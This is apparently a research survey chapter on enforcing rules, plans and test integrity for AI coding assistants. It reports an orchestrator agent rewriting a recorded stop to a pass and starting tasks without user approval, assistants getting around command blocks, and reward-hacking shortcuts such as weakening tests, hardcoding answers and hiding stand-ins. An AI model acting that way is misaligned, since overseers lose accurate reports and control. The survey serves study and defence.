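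*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a rules file alongside an enforcing filter, which used no model and stood between the assistant and a simulated service. Three assistants, with their permission prompts switched off, worked on tasks that tempted them to cross a boundary, for example by calling a forbidden address. In 90 runs with the filter in place, the assistants tried to cross five times, three times without the rules file and twice with it, and the filter blocked all 11 forbidden requests. Five attempts are too few to show whether the rules file made a difference, but the filter's protection did not depend on it.

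### From a sentence to a check

SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, has a rule about commit messages: "Keep the first line 71 characters or less." Dang and colleagues use it to show how a written rule becomes an automatic check.

Claude Opus 5 first read each project's contributor documentation and copied out every obligation, and a person compared the results with the source. When a sentence contained several obligations, the model separated them so that each checker would test only one. It also recorded the surrounding text, which often grants exceptions. For pull request templates, the model had to read the raw files because the normal web view hides comments, and without its comment a rule can be read as its opposite.

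Each rule then splits into a condition, which selects what the rule applies to, and a requirement. For SymPy, the condition selects every commit the assistant made, and the requirement is that the first line of the commit message has at most 71 characters. If the condition selects nothing, the verdict is "not applicable" instead of "pass". Otherwise, an assistant that made no commits would get credit for following every rule about commits.

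The next step filters for rules that a program can check. It keeps a rule only if the rule concerns evidence that a program can open, governs the contributor's own actions and is mandatory. A rule's wording alone may not show whether it is mandatory. Django has an almost identical limit of 72 characters, but its documentation allows deviations, so Dang and colleagues classed it as a recommendation and gave it no checker. The filter reduced 1,759 extracted rules to 989 that a run could provide evidence for, and then to 823 that were mandatory.

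Claude Opus 5 also wrote the checkers, which average 43 lines. A simplified version for SymPy's rule needs only a few:

```python
def applies_to(run):
    return run.commits              # none means "not applicable"

def satisfied(commit):
    first_line = commit.message.split("\n")[0]
    return len(first_line) <= 71
```

Before accepting a checker, the system runs it on a case that complies, a case that breaks the rule and a case to which the rule does not apply. If any verdict is wrong, the model revises the code. For a rule that limits summaries to 71 characters, Dang and colleagues illustrate the first two cases with summaries of 41 and 93 characters. Those lengths would not reveal the common mistake of writing `< 71` instead of `<= 71`, because the faulty checker would still accept 41 and reject 93. Tests on 71 and 72 characters would expose the mistake, since the checker would wrongly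 reject the 71-character summary.

Two software engineers then independently audited a sample of 150 of the 823 checkers and agreed on 94.0% of the verdicts. The acceptance rate, weighted by project, was 87.2%, which suggests that about one checker in eight is faulty. The most common fault was a condition that matched too much. For example, a checker for the online shop's rule against editing the tax module would have this fault if it matched every path containing "tax", because it would also block edits to `syntax.css`.

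Dang and colleagues did not repair or remove any checkers after the audit, so some of the violations they report are probably false. But the main result doesn't seem to depend on their vaguest checkers, because compliance rates changed by at most 4.7 percentage points when they counted only the 294 checkers that determine exactly whether their rule was followed.

The other 529 are approximate, meaning they test for a visible sign of what the rule requires. For example, Django requires commit summaries in the past tense, but no short program can decide English tense in general. The checker instead accepts a verb that ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms. On 3,661 commits with a clear tense, its results matched a human reader's 99.6% of the time. Its mistakes included rejecting "Doc'd", short for "documented".

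A checker also has to separate the faults the assistant is responsible for from those it isn't. SWE-CC applies formatting rules only to lines that the diff changed. If an assistant edits a function, it must keep the function's documentation consistent, but it isn't responsible for the style of sentences that somebody else wrote. Without such limits, a one-line fix could fail because of faults that had been in the file for years.

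### Rules from files, corrections and existing code

SWE-CC grades runs after they finish. Three other systems are meant to influence the assistant while it works, and their rules come from different sources.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) starts from instruction files. It tracks the headings above each rule, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" and "Testing" does not apply to the whole project. One model rewrites each rule as a complete statement, and another turns that statement into code.

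Some of the resulting checks intercept shell commands. ContextCov puts a small wrapper in front of programs such as npm, which installs JavaScript packages, and the wrapper blocks forbidden commands and returns an explanation of the rule. Other checks examine the structure of the code or trace which modules import which. Neither method can check rules about the purpose of code, so a language model reviews the change against those rules and issues a warning without blocking it. Sharma designed the system for well-meaning assistants, and a command that gave the full path to npm would bypass the wrapper.

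*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) learns rules from users' corrections, such as a request to clean up temporary files before finishing. It determines whether a correction should last and where it applies, then handles the rule in one of four ways. A program can check a simple rule with no conditions or exceptions, while a language model checks a rule that requires interpretation. Either kind of check takes effect only if it gives the expected verdict on generated examples, which a separate model has labelled without seeing the intended answers. If the system cannot validate any check but the rule is clear, the rule remains as guidance. A rule with an unclear meaning stays inactive.

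He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, describe RepoNorm, which also infers unwritten rules from existing code. In Jinja, a library for generating web pages, the functions `first` and `last` return an "undefined" value when a list is empty. RepoNorm might infer that every function that reduces a list to one value does this. It then searches for counterexamples, finds that `sum` returns zero for an empty list, and narrows the rule to functions that pick one item from the list. RepoNorm checks whether the rules are true of the repository, but it doesn't check the assistant's changes. The assistant receives the accepted rules as pages of text, and doubtful rules are held for review.

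| | ContextCov | TellOnce | RepoNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of rules | Instruction files | Users' corrections | Documentation, settings and existing code |
| When it acts | Before commands run, and on changes to the code | During the task and before delivery | Before the task, as guidance |
| Ambiguous rules | Reads them strictly | Leaves them inactive | Holds them for review |
| Accuracy | 82.81% of sampled violations were real | Activates only checks that pass on generated examples | 86% of sampled rules were correct |
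| Effect on compliance | 67.0% to 88.3% of patches had no violations | 54.0% to 70.1% of preferences met | Average rose from 58–66% to 63–73%, depending on the model |

The percentages in the last row measure different things. ContextCov's result comes from 300 tasks, and the same checks that gave the assistant feedback also graded the finished work. An assistant that gets feedback from the checks and up to five chances to correct its work should score better on them, even if some of the checks are wrong. Independent tests suggest the feedback was not harmful overall. Assistants with ContextCov solved 57.3% of the tasks, compared with 53.0% without feedback and 52.3% with criticism from another language model.

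The baseline violation rate also depends on who chose the rules. ContextCov and SWE-CC use the same 12 projects, yet ContextCov found no violations in 67.0% of patches written without feedback, while SWE-CC runs that solved their task broke an average of 7.7 rules. For ContextCov, Sharma had a model write new instruction files from each project's documentation and settings. SWE-CC's rules cover more of the contribution, including the text of the pull request.

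TellOnce tested assistants on a small set of 29 preferences, all from one user's history. Assistants met 31.6% of them with no rules, 55.0% with the full list of rules as text and 54.0% with only the relevant rules as text. Turning the relevant rules into explicit checks raised compliance to 70.1%, so checking the rules seems to have helped more than selecting the relevant ones. In a larger test with simulated users, checking and revision reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's violation rate on the ClawArena benchmark from 49.8% to 34.7%. On travel-planning tasks, where text alone already worked fairly well, violations fell by only 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points across three models.

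RepoNorm helped most with work that functional tests don't check, such as adding an entry to the changelog. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, compliance with these contribution rules rose from 33.8% to 49.2%, while compliance with rules about the program's behaviour stayed near 96%. Because RepoNorm accepts rules cautiously, those it accepted fully covered only 21.88% of the rules He and colleagues considered relevant to their tasks. When another model reviewed the doubtful rules and accepted more, coverage rose to 52.50%, but the share of correct rules fell from 86% to 75.17%.

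A project can also store a check alongside the procedure it applies to. Assistants increasingly use skills, which are packages of instructions for a particular kind of task. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) adds validators to skills. Validators are deterministic scripts that check that work meets an organisation's standards, without waiting for a person's approval. For example, a skill for creating a new service might include a script that checks the service's name and settings.

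Yahoo has deployed 87 skills designed this way, and 67 surveyed engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. The survey did not measure how accurate the validators were or how many faults they caught. A skill that only tells the assistant to run the script still relies on the assistant to comply, unless CI runs the same script.

### Rules that resist automation

Dang and colleagues extracted 1,759 rules, of which 823 (47%) ended up with a checker. The other 53% includes duplicates, 166 recommendations that the benchmark excludes by design, and rules about things the benchmark never produces, such as review discussions and screenshots of documentation. A real project would have some of that evidence. The 53% is therefore not a measure of what programs cannot check.

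Other rules are hard to automate because nobody has stated what would count as breaking them. Dang and colleagues' test for whether a rule can be automated is to write down the condition for failure. If that condition needs a word like "reasonably" or "appropriate", a program has nothing definite to check. A maintainer can still apply such a rule in review, using standards that are not in the documentation.

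Checkers only approximate many of the rules that passed the filter. The 294 exact checkers cover 17% of the extracted rules. The machine-learning library scikit-learn requires contributors to list deprecated functions in its reference documentation. The checker looks for an edit to that list but does not confirm that the contributor added the right function. Matplotlib, a plotting library, requires imported code to have a compatible licence. The checker treats only new files in one folder as imported, so it misses code that an assistant copies into any other folder.

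Some rules are precise but need evidence that isn't in the files. For example, one project requires a new test to fail on the code as it was before the fix. Checking this requires running the test in a working copy of the project before and after the change. SWE-CC cannot do that because it grades stored records, which is the main reason it could grade only 27% of the code-quality rules that applied. A CI service could check many of the rest.

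Checkers for rules that rarely apply are hard to test in advance. The bug fixes in SWE-CC never triggered 304 of the 823 rules, and many of those 304 concern documentation or procedures such as retiring an old function. A project that enforced their checkers would learn how they behave on real work only when a change triggered them.

### What a wrong checker costs

A faulty checker distorts a statistic when it is used in a benchmark, but in a hook or merge gate it blocks legitimate work or lets a violation through. Even when a checker is rarely wrong, many of its rejections can be mistakes. Suppose a rule applies to 1,000 changes and assistants break it in 20. A checker that catches all 20 but wrongly rejects 2% of the rest will also reject about 20 good changes, so about half of its rejections will be mistakes.

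Sharma also tested ContextCov's checks on existing code. They reported 5,435 possible violations across the 12 projects, and human annotators confirmed 82.81% of the 384 they examined. About one alarm in six was therefore false. The sample contains only alarms, so it provides no information about violations the checks missed.

An assistant may respond to a false alarm by changing correct code until the alarm stops. ContextCov allows five rounds of correction, and 29 of its 300 runs used all five. On the project pylint, for which it had generated the most checks, assistants solved three of six tasks without feedback and none with ContextCov. Six tasks are too few to show that the checks caused the drop, and on Django the number of solved tasks rose from 68 to 77 out of 114. Still, an overall gain across many projects could include losses in one where the checks fit badly.

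ContextCov reads ambiguous rules strictly, deliberately accepting more false alarms. Given the rule "Use pnpm", which names one program for installing JavaScript packages, it blocks three others everywhere in the project. Sharma argues that developers can notice a false alarm and clarify the rule, whereas a missed violation stays hidden and adds to later maintenance work. That argument is strongest for commands that can't be undone and weaker for matters of style, where repeated false alarms may do more harm than the violations.

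TellOnce avoids those interruptions by leaving unclear rules inactive, but it also loses any protection those rules might have offered. RepoNorm holds doubtful rules for review, which works only if someone reviews them.

A missed violation can also make the team less careful. If a dashboard shows that every licence check passed, reviewers have less reason to ask where a file came from. Keeping a rule's original wording next to its checker lets reviewers see how much of the rule the checker tests. ContextCov stores the two together in a file that developers can edit before the checks take effect.

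### Rules that conflict or go out of date

Teams cannot simply copy checkers from one project to another. Only 12 of SWE-CC's 823 rules closely resemble a rule in a different project, and some rules conflict. Django requires an issue number in the commit message, while Flask, another web framework, forbids one, so a checker written for either rule would reject every correct commit in the other project.

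Rules within a project can also conflict. When two statements of the same obligation differed, Dang and colleagues enforced the stricter one, since a contributor who satisfies it satisfies both. That method does not work when following one rule means breaking another. Dhuri's rules file told assistants to add idempotency keys, which let a service recognise a repeated request, but it also told them to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks did not ask for keys.

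Three assistants followed the task, and their scores on Dhuri's hidden tests barely changed. Codex CLI added idempotency keys, and its score fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. Dhuri wrote the tests to favour the task, so the drop shows a difference in interpretation more than a loss of skill. A checker for idempotency keys would have passed Codex CLI and failed the other three. The team has to decide which rule takes priority before it automates either.

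Rules also go out of date as the code changes. Treude and Baltes searched the instruction files of 356 repositories for references to code that no longer existed and found some in 23.0%, according to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026). Active projects have this problem too. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) found that one of the software company Supabase's skill files for assistants still listed version 18 of the React library for 13 days after the company moved its dashboard to version 19.

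Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex CLI followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. Xu and Wu suggest that the tools favor the file because models receive it as an instruction, while they receive existing code as tool output, which they learn to treat as less authoritative.

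Adding one sentence that gave existing code priority over documentation raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The experiment covered only cases in which the documentation was out of date. If a team documents a new convention before converting its old code, the same sentence would presumably lead assistants to keep following the old one.

Enforcement can make an outdated rule more harmful or easier to notice. A check generated from a stale file would reject new code that matches the rest of the project and accept a rewrite like those by Codex CLI. Sharma considers these blocks useful because they force developers to correct either the code or the rule. But if the assistant quietly changes its code to satisfy the check, developers may never see the conflict.

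A stale rule can also produce a misleading pass. In an experiment in *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), the instruction file gave a test command for a folder that no longer existed. The assistant ran the command, but no tests ran. A checker that only looked for the command in the trajectory would have recorded the rule as satisfied. It would also need to check how many tests ran.

ContextCov regenerates a check when somebody edits the rule behind it, but it cannot detect when a change to the code has made the rule outdated. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a script that looks for such cases. At the start of each session, the script compares recent commits with a map of which specification covers which files, and warns the assistant if the code has changed but its specification has not. On at least two occasions, outdated documents had led the project's assistants to write code that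 conflicted with recent changes. The script detects only that a specification may be outdated, so a developer still has to read it and decide whether the rule or the new code is wrong.

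## Can a plan be checked before the code is written?

Unlike a project's rules, which apply to every change, a plan describes one change before it is made. If the assistant writes its plan in a fixed format, a program can check parts of it before any code changes, and a person can judge whether it solves the right problem. Finding a mistake at this stage takes a few minutes of reading, but if the mistake is found only in review, the assistant may have to redo the whole change.

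### What a checkable plan contains

The online shop has noticed that its code counts wholesale payment terms from the invoice date, although the contract counts from delivery. The developer asks the assistant to correct the code, and also the due dates already stored for unpaid invoices. The assistant might propose this plan:

```yaml
base_commit: 7c1e9ab
goal: count wholesale payment terms from delivery
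out_of_scope: [retail invoices, late fees]
read: [orders/models.py]
change: [billing/wholesale.py, tests/test_wholesale.py]
create: [scripts/recalculate_due.py]
must_stay_true:
  - retail due dates do not change
  - paid invoices keep their due dates
steps:
  - id: code
    do: count from the delivery date and test a late delivery
    check: pytest tests/test_wholesale.py
  - id: script
    needs: [code]
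    do: write a script that corrects unpaid invoices
    check: python scripts/recalculate_due.py --dry-run
  - id: run
    needs: [script]
    do: run the script on the live database
    check: python scripts/recalculate_due.py --compare
    risk: overwrites stored dates, needs a person's approval
    undo: restore the dates from the table invoices_backup
```

*Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) presents a system that requires every plan to state which version of the code it describes, the intended operations, their dependencies, conditions to preserve and commands that test the result. The version matters because the plan may no longer fit if somebody else's change merges first.

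*OSFOUNDRY* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses plans for work on operating systems. Each plan states its goals and non-goals, which code the assistant may change and how to recognise success. A separate specification records what must stay true as the code changes. Linux developers, for example, have twice replaced the algorithm that shares out processor time while keeping the interface that the rest of the system uses. On 11 Linux bug fixes, OSFoundry was 1.8 times as accurate as Codex with GPT-5.5. The sample is small, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the plan because OSFoundry also adds a reviewing agent and a store of expert knowledge.

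### Plan modes and spec-driven development

Cursor, Claude Code and some other assistants have a plan mode. The assistant reads the code and proposes steps, which the developer approves or corrects before editing starts. The plan is usually ordinary prose in a chat session, so teammates can't see it and later sessions may not have it.

Spec-driven development keeps the plan in the repository. The developer and the assistant write a specification of what the software should do, and the assistant works from that document. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories. Nearly all date from 2025 or later.

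GitHub's Spec Kit divides the work into four stages: specify, plan, tasks and implement. The specification covers what to build, the plan covers how, and the task list breaks the plan into steps. Amazon's Kiro uses a similar sequence of three files, for requirements, design and tasks. Spec Kit also offers a read-only analysis step that reports problems in fixed categories.

Developers often mix these documents. Agarwal and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 specifications and estimated that 77.6% contain details of how to build the software. Three quarters of those name particular classes, functions, files or library versions. Such details make a specification easier to verify, because a program can check whether the names exist, but they go out of date as soon as someone renames a function.

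### What a program can verify

*Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) adds checks after each Spec Kit stage. The checks on the planning documents test whether the files named in the plan exist, whether the project has the required libraries and whether the tasks are in a workable order. A language model does some of this checking, but an ordinary program could make many of the same checks if the plan had a fixed format.

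| Part of the plan | What a program can establish | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The files to read or change exist, and the files to create do not | Whether these are the right files |
| Order | Every prerequisite is in the plan, and no steps wait for each other in a circle | Whether the plan leaves out a step |
| Permissions | The project's rules allow every path | Whether the task needs that path |
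| Checks | Every step has a command that runs | Whether the command would expose a faulty step |
| Risky operations | Each one has an approval and an `undo` entry | Whether the undo would work |
| Goal | The entry isn't empty | Whether it is what the developer wants |

The program looks for a circle by repeatedly crossing out any step whose prerequisites it has already crossed out. In the shop's plan, it crosses out `code`, then `script`, then `run`. If it could not cross out any of the remaining steps, the plan would contain a circle and could never finish.

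The shop's plan passes every check in the middle column, but it has a serious flaw. The last step relies on a table called `invoices_backup`, which no step creates. A program that only checks for an `undo` entry accepts the plan, while a careful reader would probably ask where the backup comes from.

Once the code exists, a program can also test whether a check is relevant to it. In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) had assistants translate a particle physics program from Fortran to C++. To test a benchmark, their tools deliberately altered the translated file and confirmed that the benchmark's result changed. They compared the unaltered file with the original program only after this test passed. The shop could do the same by breaking `payment_due` and confirming that its test fails.

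None of these checks can show that the plan's assumptions about the world are true. The shop's first attempt could have had a plan that passed every check but counted from the wrong date.

### Holding the assistant to its plan

An approved plan has little value if the assistant can ignore it. The strictest remedy is plan-first execution, in which a program runs the approved steps and nothing else. In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a model writes the entire plan before any tool runs. A program checks it, and an interpreter then executes it without adding, removing or reordering steps. The model never sees the tools' results, so instructions hidden in an email or web page can't change the plan.

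Girrens and Wang tested SPA on general tasks, such as handling email, not on programming. With a strict check on which data may influence which actions, SPA blocked every attack in the main benchmark. But the share of tasks it completed fell from 53.0% without the check to 29.0% with it, mainly because many legitimate tasks require acting on outside information. Programming would be harder still, because an assistant often has to read the code or see a test fail before it can determine which line to change. SPA allows branches and loops, but the model would have to cover every case in advance.

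*RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) lets people write plans in ordinary language with a few keywords. One keyword, FORALL, makes the system repeat a step for every item in a list, because models often process only some of the items. RunAgent is more flexible than SPA but less strict, because a model judges whether a condition holds, and if a step keeps failing, the system accepts a model's answer and continues.

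Teams can also let the assistant choose the steps, and enforce only the approved plan's list of files that it may change or create. The change is within scope if every file that the assistant changed, created or deleted is on that list.

Halfway through the shop's task, the comparison might give:

```text
P     = {billing/wholesale.py, tests/test_wholesale.py,
         scripts/recalculate_due.py}
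D     = {billing/wholesale.py, tests/test_wholesale.py,
         billing/reminders.py}

D − P = {billing/reminders.py}
P − D = {scripts/recalculate_due.py}
```

The assistant has edited the reminder emails, which the plan didn't mention. That could be a mistake, or the assistant may have discovered that the reminders contain their own copy of the payment rule. The test can't distinguish these cases, so a person has to approve a new plan or reject the edit. If the assistant could add files to P without approval, it could always make the test pass. The other difference, P − D, shows that the script is still missing. This isn't always an error, because a planned edit can turn out to be unnecessary.

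The result also depends on how the program collects D. Git normally treats a moved file as a rename and lists only its new name, so the program should switch off rename detection to see the deletion too. Git also omits untracked files that match the project's ignore rules. Running the script on the live database also adds nothing to D, even though it changes thousands of due dates.

Now suppose the assistant undoes its edit to the reminders and writes the script, so that D equals P. The diff for `billing/wholesale.py` contains two edits:

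```diff
 def payment_due(order):
-    return add_workdays(order.invoiced_on, 10, "DE")
+    return add_workdays(order.delivered_on, 10, "DE")

 def late_fee(invoice):
-    return invoice.total * Decimal("0.01")
+    return invoice.total * Decimal("0.10")
```

The first edit is correct. The second raises the late fee from 1% to 10%, although the plan excluded late fees. The scope test still passes because it compares only file names, and both functions are in a file the assistant may edit.

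### Limits smaller than a file

A plan could list functions or lines instead of whole files, which would catch the edit to the late fee. Claim Plane can work this way. Nikolaev designed it for several assistants editing one repository at the same time, when their changes may each work alone but fail together.

Each assistant declares its edits in advance as either committed or contingent. A committed edit reserves that part of the code immediately. A contingent edit is one the assistant may need later, and the system decides whether to allow it when the assistant first attempts it. A program admits a plan only if the plan doesn't conflict with other active plans and the dependencies between plans aren't circular. Every edit must pass through a broker, a program that applies the edit only if the plan covers it. An assistant that can write to the files by another route can still make edits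 outside its plan.

In a second paper, *Claim Plane*, Nikolaev (2026) tested the system on 30 pairs of features for Python projects, running each pair three times under each method. A pair passed only if both features worked and the combined code passed its tests.

| Method | Pairs that passed | Runs in which the assistants took turns |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 23.3% | 0% |
| Reserve everything in the plan at the start | 50.0% | 96.7% |
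| Decide on contingent edits when they arise | 22.2% | 40.0% |
| Always take turns | 50.0% | 100% |

The pass rate more than doubled when everything was reserved, but only because this made the assistants take turns nearly every time. A simple queue with no plans did equally well. The 30 pairs come from only seven underlying tasks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Deciding on contingent edits later allowed more parallel work, but 46 of the 90 runs ended when an assistant attempted an edit that its plan didn't cover. In 45 of the 46, the plan listed the file but not that part of it, so a check on whole files would have allowed the edit. Thirty of these attempts were more than ten lines from any declared region, so slightly wider margins would not have allowed them. Assistants could not request amendments to their plans, a feature Nikolaev intends to add. Without it, a check on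 lines catches more stray edits than a check on whole files, but it also stops work that the planner failed to foresee.

### When the assistant checks its own scope

In Abdo and Brom's workflow, the assistant applied the scope test to its own work. They followed nine pieces of work in seven projects, including four pieces of software, two book revisions and their own paper. Each piece was meant to pass through a decision record, a specification, a plan, a task list, execution and archiving, and the user had to approve each stage before the next began.

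An orchestrating agent gave each task to a separate executing agent, along with a list of files it could change. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compared the size and modification time of every file with a record from the start of the session. The set of files allowed to differ from that record grew with each completed task, so a later task could alter an earlier task's file unnoticed.

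The table shows why 11 of the 247 checks were flagged and in which four the orchestrator stopped as its instructions required.

| Source of the undeclared change | Flagged | Stopped by the check |
|---|---|---|
| File-synchronising software | 6 | 3 |
| The orchestrator, mostly at the authors' request | 3 | 0 |
| Build files produced by a test command | 1 | 0 |
| A syntax check that the executor ran on its own initiative | 1 | 1 |

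In one of the other seven cases, the orchestrator recorded a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the entry to a pass. The script edited the wrong row and left the stop on record, but work continued anyway. Abdo and Brom also found undeclared changes that the orchestrator had recorded as clean, and at least three occasions when it started a new baseline that included such changes. The count of 11 flagged checks is therefore incomplete.

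The executor left only one undeclared change in the project folder. This may mean the file lists worked, but the study had no comparison group to confirm it.

The workflow also had a reviewing agent, which looked for defects from a fixed list for each stage. It reported at least one blocking defect in the first review of 15 of 20 documents, including every specification and every task list. Only 5 of its 111 reports were clean, although its instructions described a clean report as the usual result. Nobody confirmed the defects independently, so it is unclear whether the reviewer was oversensitive or the documents were poor.

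The kinds of defect suggest that a program could take over some of this work. The blocking findings cite items on the defect lists 90 times. About 16 of these citations are for errors of form, such as a step with no check, an impossible order, an empty field or a wrong path. Another 9 are for checks that can't run as written, which a program might discover by trying them. Most of the rest need judgement, including the two most common faults, technical claims without proof (15) and subjective criteria for success (11).

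Plans sometimes went ahead even after a check found a fault in them. In one project the orchestrator asked its users whether to replace a chapter's figures, misread their ambiguous reply as consent and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewer objected that nobody had approved the new tasks. The orchestrator edited them and started them within two minutes without asking the users, who later ordered it to restore the figures.

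Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users, and they had Claude Code analyse logs that Claude Code had written. They suggest that ordinary software should run the scope test and impose the stop, but they haven't tested this.

### Limits in the prompt and limits in code

Dhruv and colleagues compared the two kinds of limit. People wrote the specification and the plan, and only people could record approvals. A script also kept the assistants from getting too far ahead of review by preventing them from starting a new group of files while three finished groups awaited approval.

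The researchers ran the same translation task 14 times. In eight runs, a program called CodeScribe controlled a loop between an author agent and a reviewer agent. CodeScribe capped the number of steps, rejected forbidden tool calls and protected certain files. In three others, Claude Code ran a similar loop with the limits written in its prompt. The author agent overran its 30-step limit in these runs, once reaching 67 steps, while no agent exceeded its limit in the CodeScribe runs.

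The limits in code had no clear effect on how much work the assistants finished. With the model Opus 5, CodeScribe completed 12 to 15 files per run at about $1 per file. Claude Code's loop completed 13 files at $1.88 per file in one run and 15 files at $1.18 per file in another. The two systems also differed in how they reused earlier text and which commands they allowed, so the limits may explain only part of the difference in cost. The remaining three runs used many agents in parallel and completed 13 to 16 files at $1.98 to $2.91 per file. They cost more partly because every agent had to read the same background material.

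CodeScribe's limits on commands were easier to get around than its limit on steps. When it blocked one text-processing command, the assistant did the same job in Python, which was on the list of permitted programs. If the list includes a general programming language, an assistant can often use it to do what a blocked command would have done.

The plan also didn't specify how to translate four levels of numerical precision defined in one Fortran file. Two CodeScribe runs with Opus 5 turned them into C++ number types. The third Opus 5 run and all three runs with GPT-5.6 Sol wrote plain integers instead, and one of those four runs used the wrong integers. Both kinds of translation passed every benchmark because the rest of the translated code never used the definitions.

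The first Claude Code run flagged the file so a person could decide what to do with it. It also saved a note in its private memory, and three later runs followed the note and skipped the file along with the rest of its folder. The note didn't appear in the team's records. A team that relies on an approved plan therefore needs to know what else the assistant has read.

### Whether planning improves the result

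Taghavi and Bhavani compared direct coding with the full Spec Kit workflow on 32 features from five open-source projects. They ran each feature with and without their additional checks, for 128 runs in total. A language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| | Without the additional checks | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Direct coding | 3.46 | 3.50 |
| Specification, plan and task list first | 3.51 | 3.66 |

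The planning documents alone raised the score by only 0.05, although these runs had a limit of 90 minutes instead of 40. The documents lowered the score on two of the five projects, from 3.75 to 3.35 on Airflow and from 3.21 to 3.10 on FastAPI. Adding the checks to the full workflow raised the overall score by 0.15 but increased the average time from 24 to 37 minutes. Nearly all of the projects' existing tests passed under every method, so these tests could hardly have shown a difference between the methods.

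People compared the results without knowing which version produced them, and their votes did not confirm the improvement. On six features, 19 votes favoured the full workflow without the checks, 8 favoured the version with them and 33 were ties. Six features are too few to show that the checks did harm, but the votes cast doubt on the model's scores. Every plan was approved automatically, so the experiment can't show what human review would add.

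Developers who use spec-driven development are more positive. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 of them, eight of whom had built spec-driven development tools, and also analysed Reddit discussions and 266 active repositories. Most interviewees said that specifications made assistants more reliable and reduced rework and supervision, but they couldn't separate this benefit from improvements in the models over the same period. The interviewees were also interested enough in the method to volunteer.

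One team on Reddit reported that working from specifications took about twice as long as direct prompting and used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. After months of use, the team couldn't show that its code had improved. Most developers avoided the method for small tasks and bug fixes, and one said there was no time for it during an emergency repair. Such a repair can change how the software behaves without anyone recording the change in a specification.

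A specification can also stop matching the code. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a specification that requires login sessions to expire after 30 minutes. The code is wrong if the assistant writes 60, but the specification is wrong if the team later decides on 60 and nobody updates the document. A program that compares the two can report the mismatch but can't determine which one to correct.

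Most of the interviewed users read specifications only in part or asked another model to review them. In the repositories, 98.3% of specification files with a recorded history had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on them, though people may have discussed the files elsewhere. An approval doesn't show that anyone read the plan closely. Agarwal and colleagues recommend that a person at least write or approve the criteria for success, even if the assistant writes everything else.

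They also suggest that much of the benefit may come from making developers decide what they want before the assistant starts. To test this, they propose comparing three groups on the same tasks: one gives the assistant a specification, one writes a specification but withholds it from the assistant, and one writes none. If the first two groups did equally well, the benefit would come from writing the specification, and checking it with a program would add little.

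## What if the assistant can change the tests that judge it?

The shop's plan for correcting its payment terms uses a test file to check the new code, but also allows the assistant to change that file. If the test fails, the assistant can make it pass by correcting the code or by changing the test, and the CI service reports success either way.

A passing test is evidence that the code works if a developer wrote the expected result before the change, but if the assistant wrote or edited both the code and the expected result, a pass shows only that the two agree. The same problem arises when the assistant edits the other files that determine the result: fixtures (the sample data that tests load), stored outputs used for comparison, and the CI configuration, which selects the tests to run.

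### Honest updates and undeserved passes

Changing a test is often correct. The shop's existing test counts from the invoice date, so it has to change along with the code. A legitimate update like this follows from a change or correction to the requirement.

A weakened test accepts code that breaks the requirement. The assistant might remove a comparison, skip the test, or replace the expected date with whatever date the code returned. Reviewers often can't tell from the diff alone whether such a change is legitimate. For example, changing the expected date from 25 May to 24 May is correct if a new contract ignores public holidays, but otherwise it hides a fault.

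Assistants can also pass the tests without editing them, by writing code that works only for the tested cases. A payment function might check for the order used in the test and return 25 May, but give wrong dates for every other order.

Another shortcut is to invent a stand-in for something the assistant can't obtain. If the `workcal` library were unavailable, the assistant might write a module with the same name that returns the dates the tests expect. Developers often use stand-ins honestly, such as a fake payment provider that lets tests run without charging real cards. But if the assistant doesn't disclose a stand-in, the team is led to believe the real library works.

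Researchers call these undeserved passes reward hacking. The term comes from training, where developers often reward a coding model for changes that pass the tests.

### Shortcuts on ordinary tasks

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen Team, lists seven kinds of shortcut. An automated review checked for them in runs by one of the team's language models, Qwen-Turbo, on training tasks built from real pull requests.

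| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Choosing a change by guessing how the grader works | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Altering the test settings or environment | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Looking up the fix outside the project | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Retrieving the finished solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
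| Altering tests or expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% |

The categories are broad, so not every case was cheating. In one case classed as altering tests, the assistant only added a file to the test folder to reproduce a bug.

Runs with altered tests or settings had a pass rate well below the 59.99% average. The Qwen Team attributes this to precautions such as removing later commits from the project history. Another possible explanation is that the assistant tried these shortcuts mostly on tasks it was already failing.

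The team then trained the model with a monitor that read whole trajectories and reduced the reward for shortcuts. On three benchmarks, the average share of runs that passed with a flagged shortcut was 28.57% without the monitor and 0.56% with it. The share that passed with no flagged shortcut was 40.22% without the monitor and 60.53% with it. Because the same monitor penalised and counted the shortcuts, the model may partly have learned to avoid the patterns that the monitor recognised.

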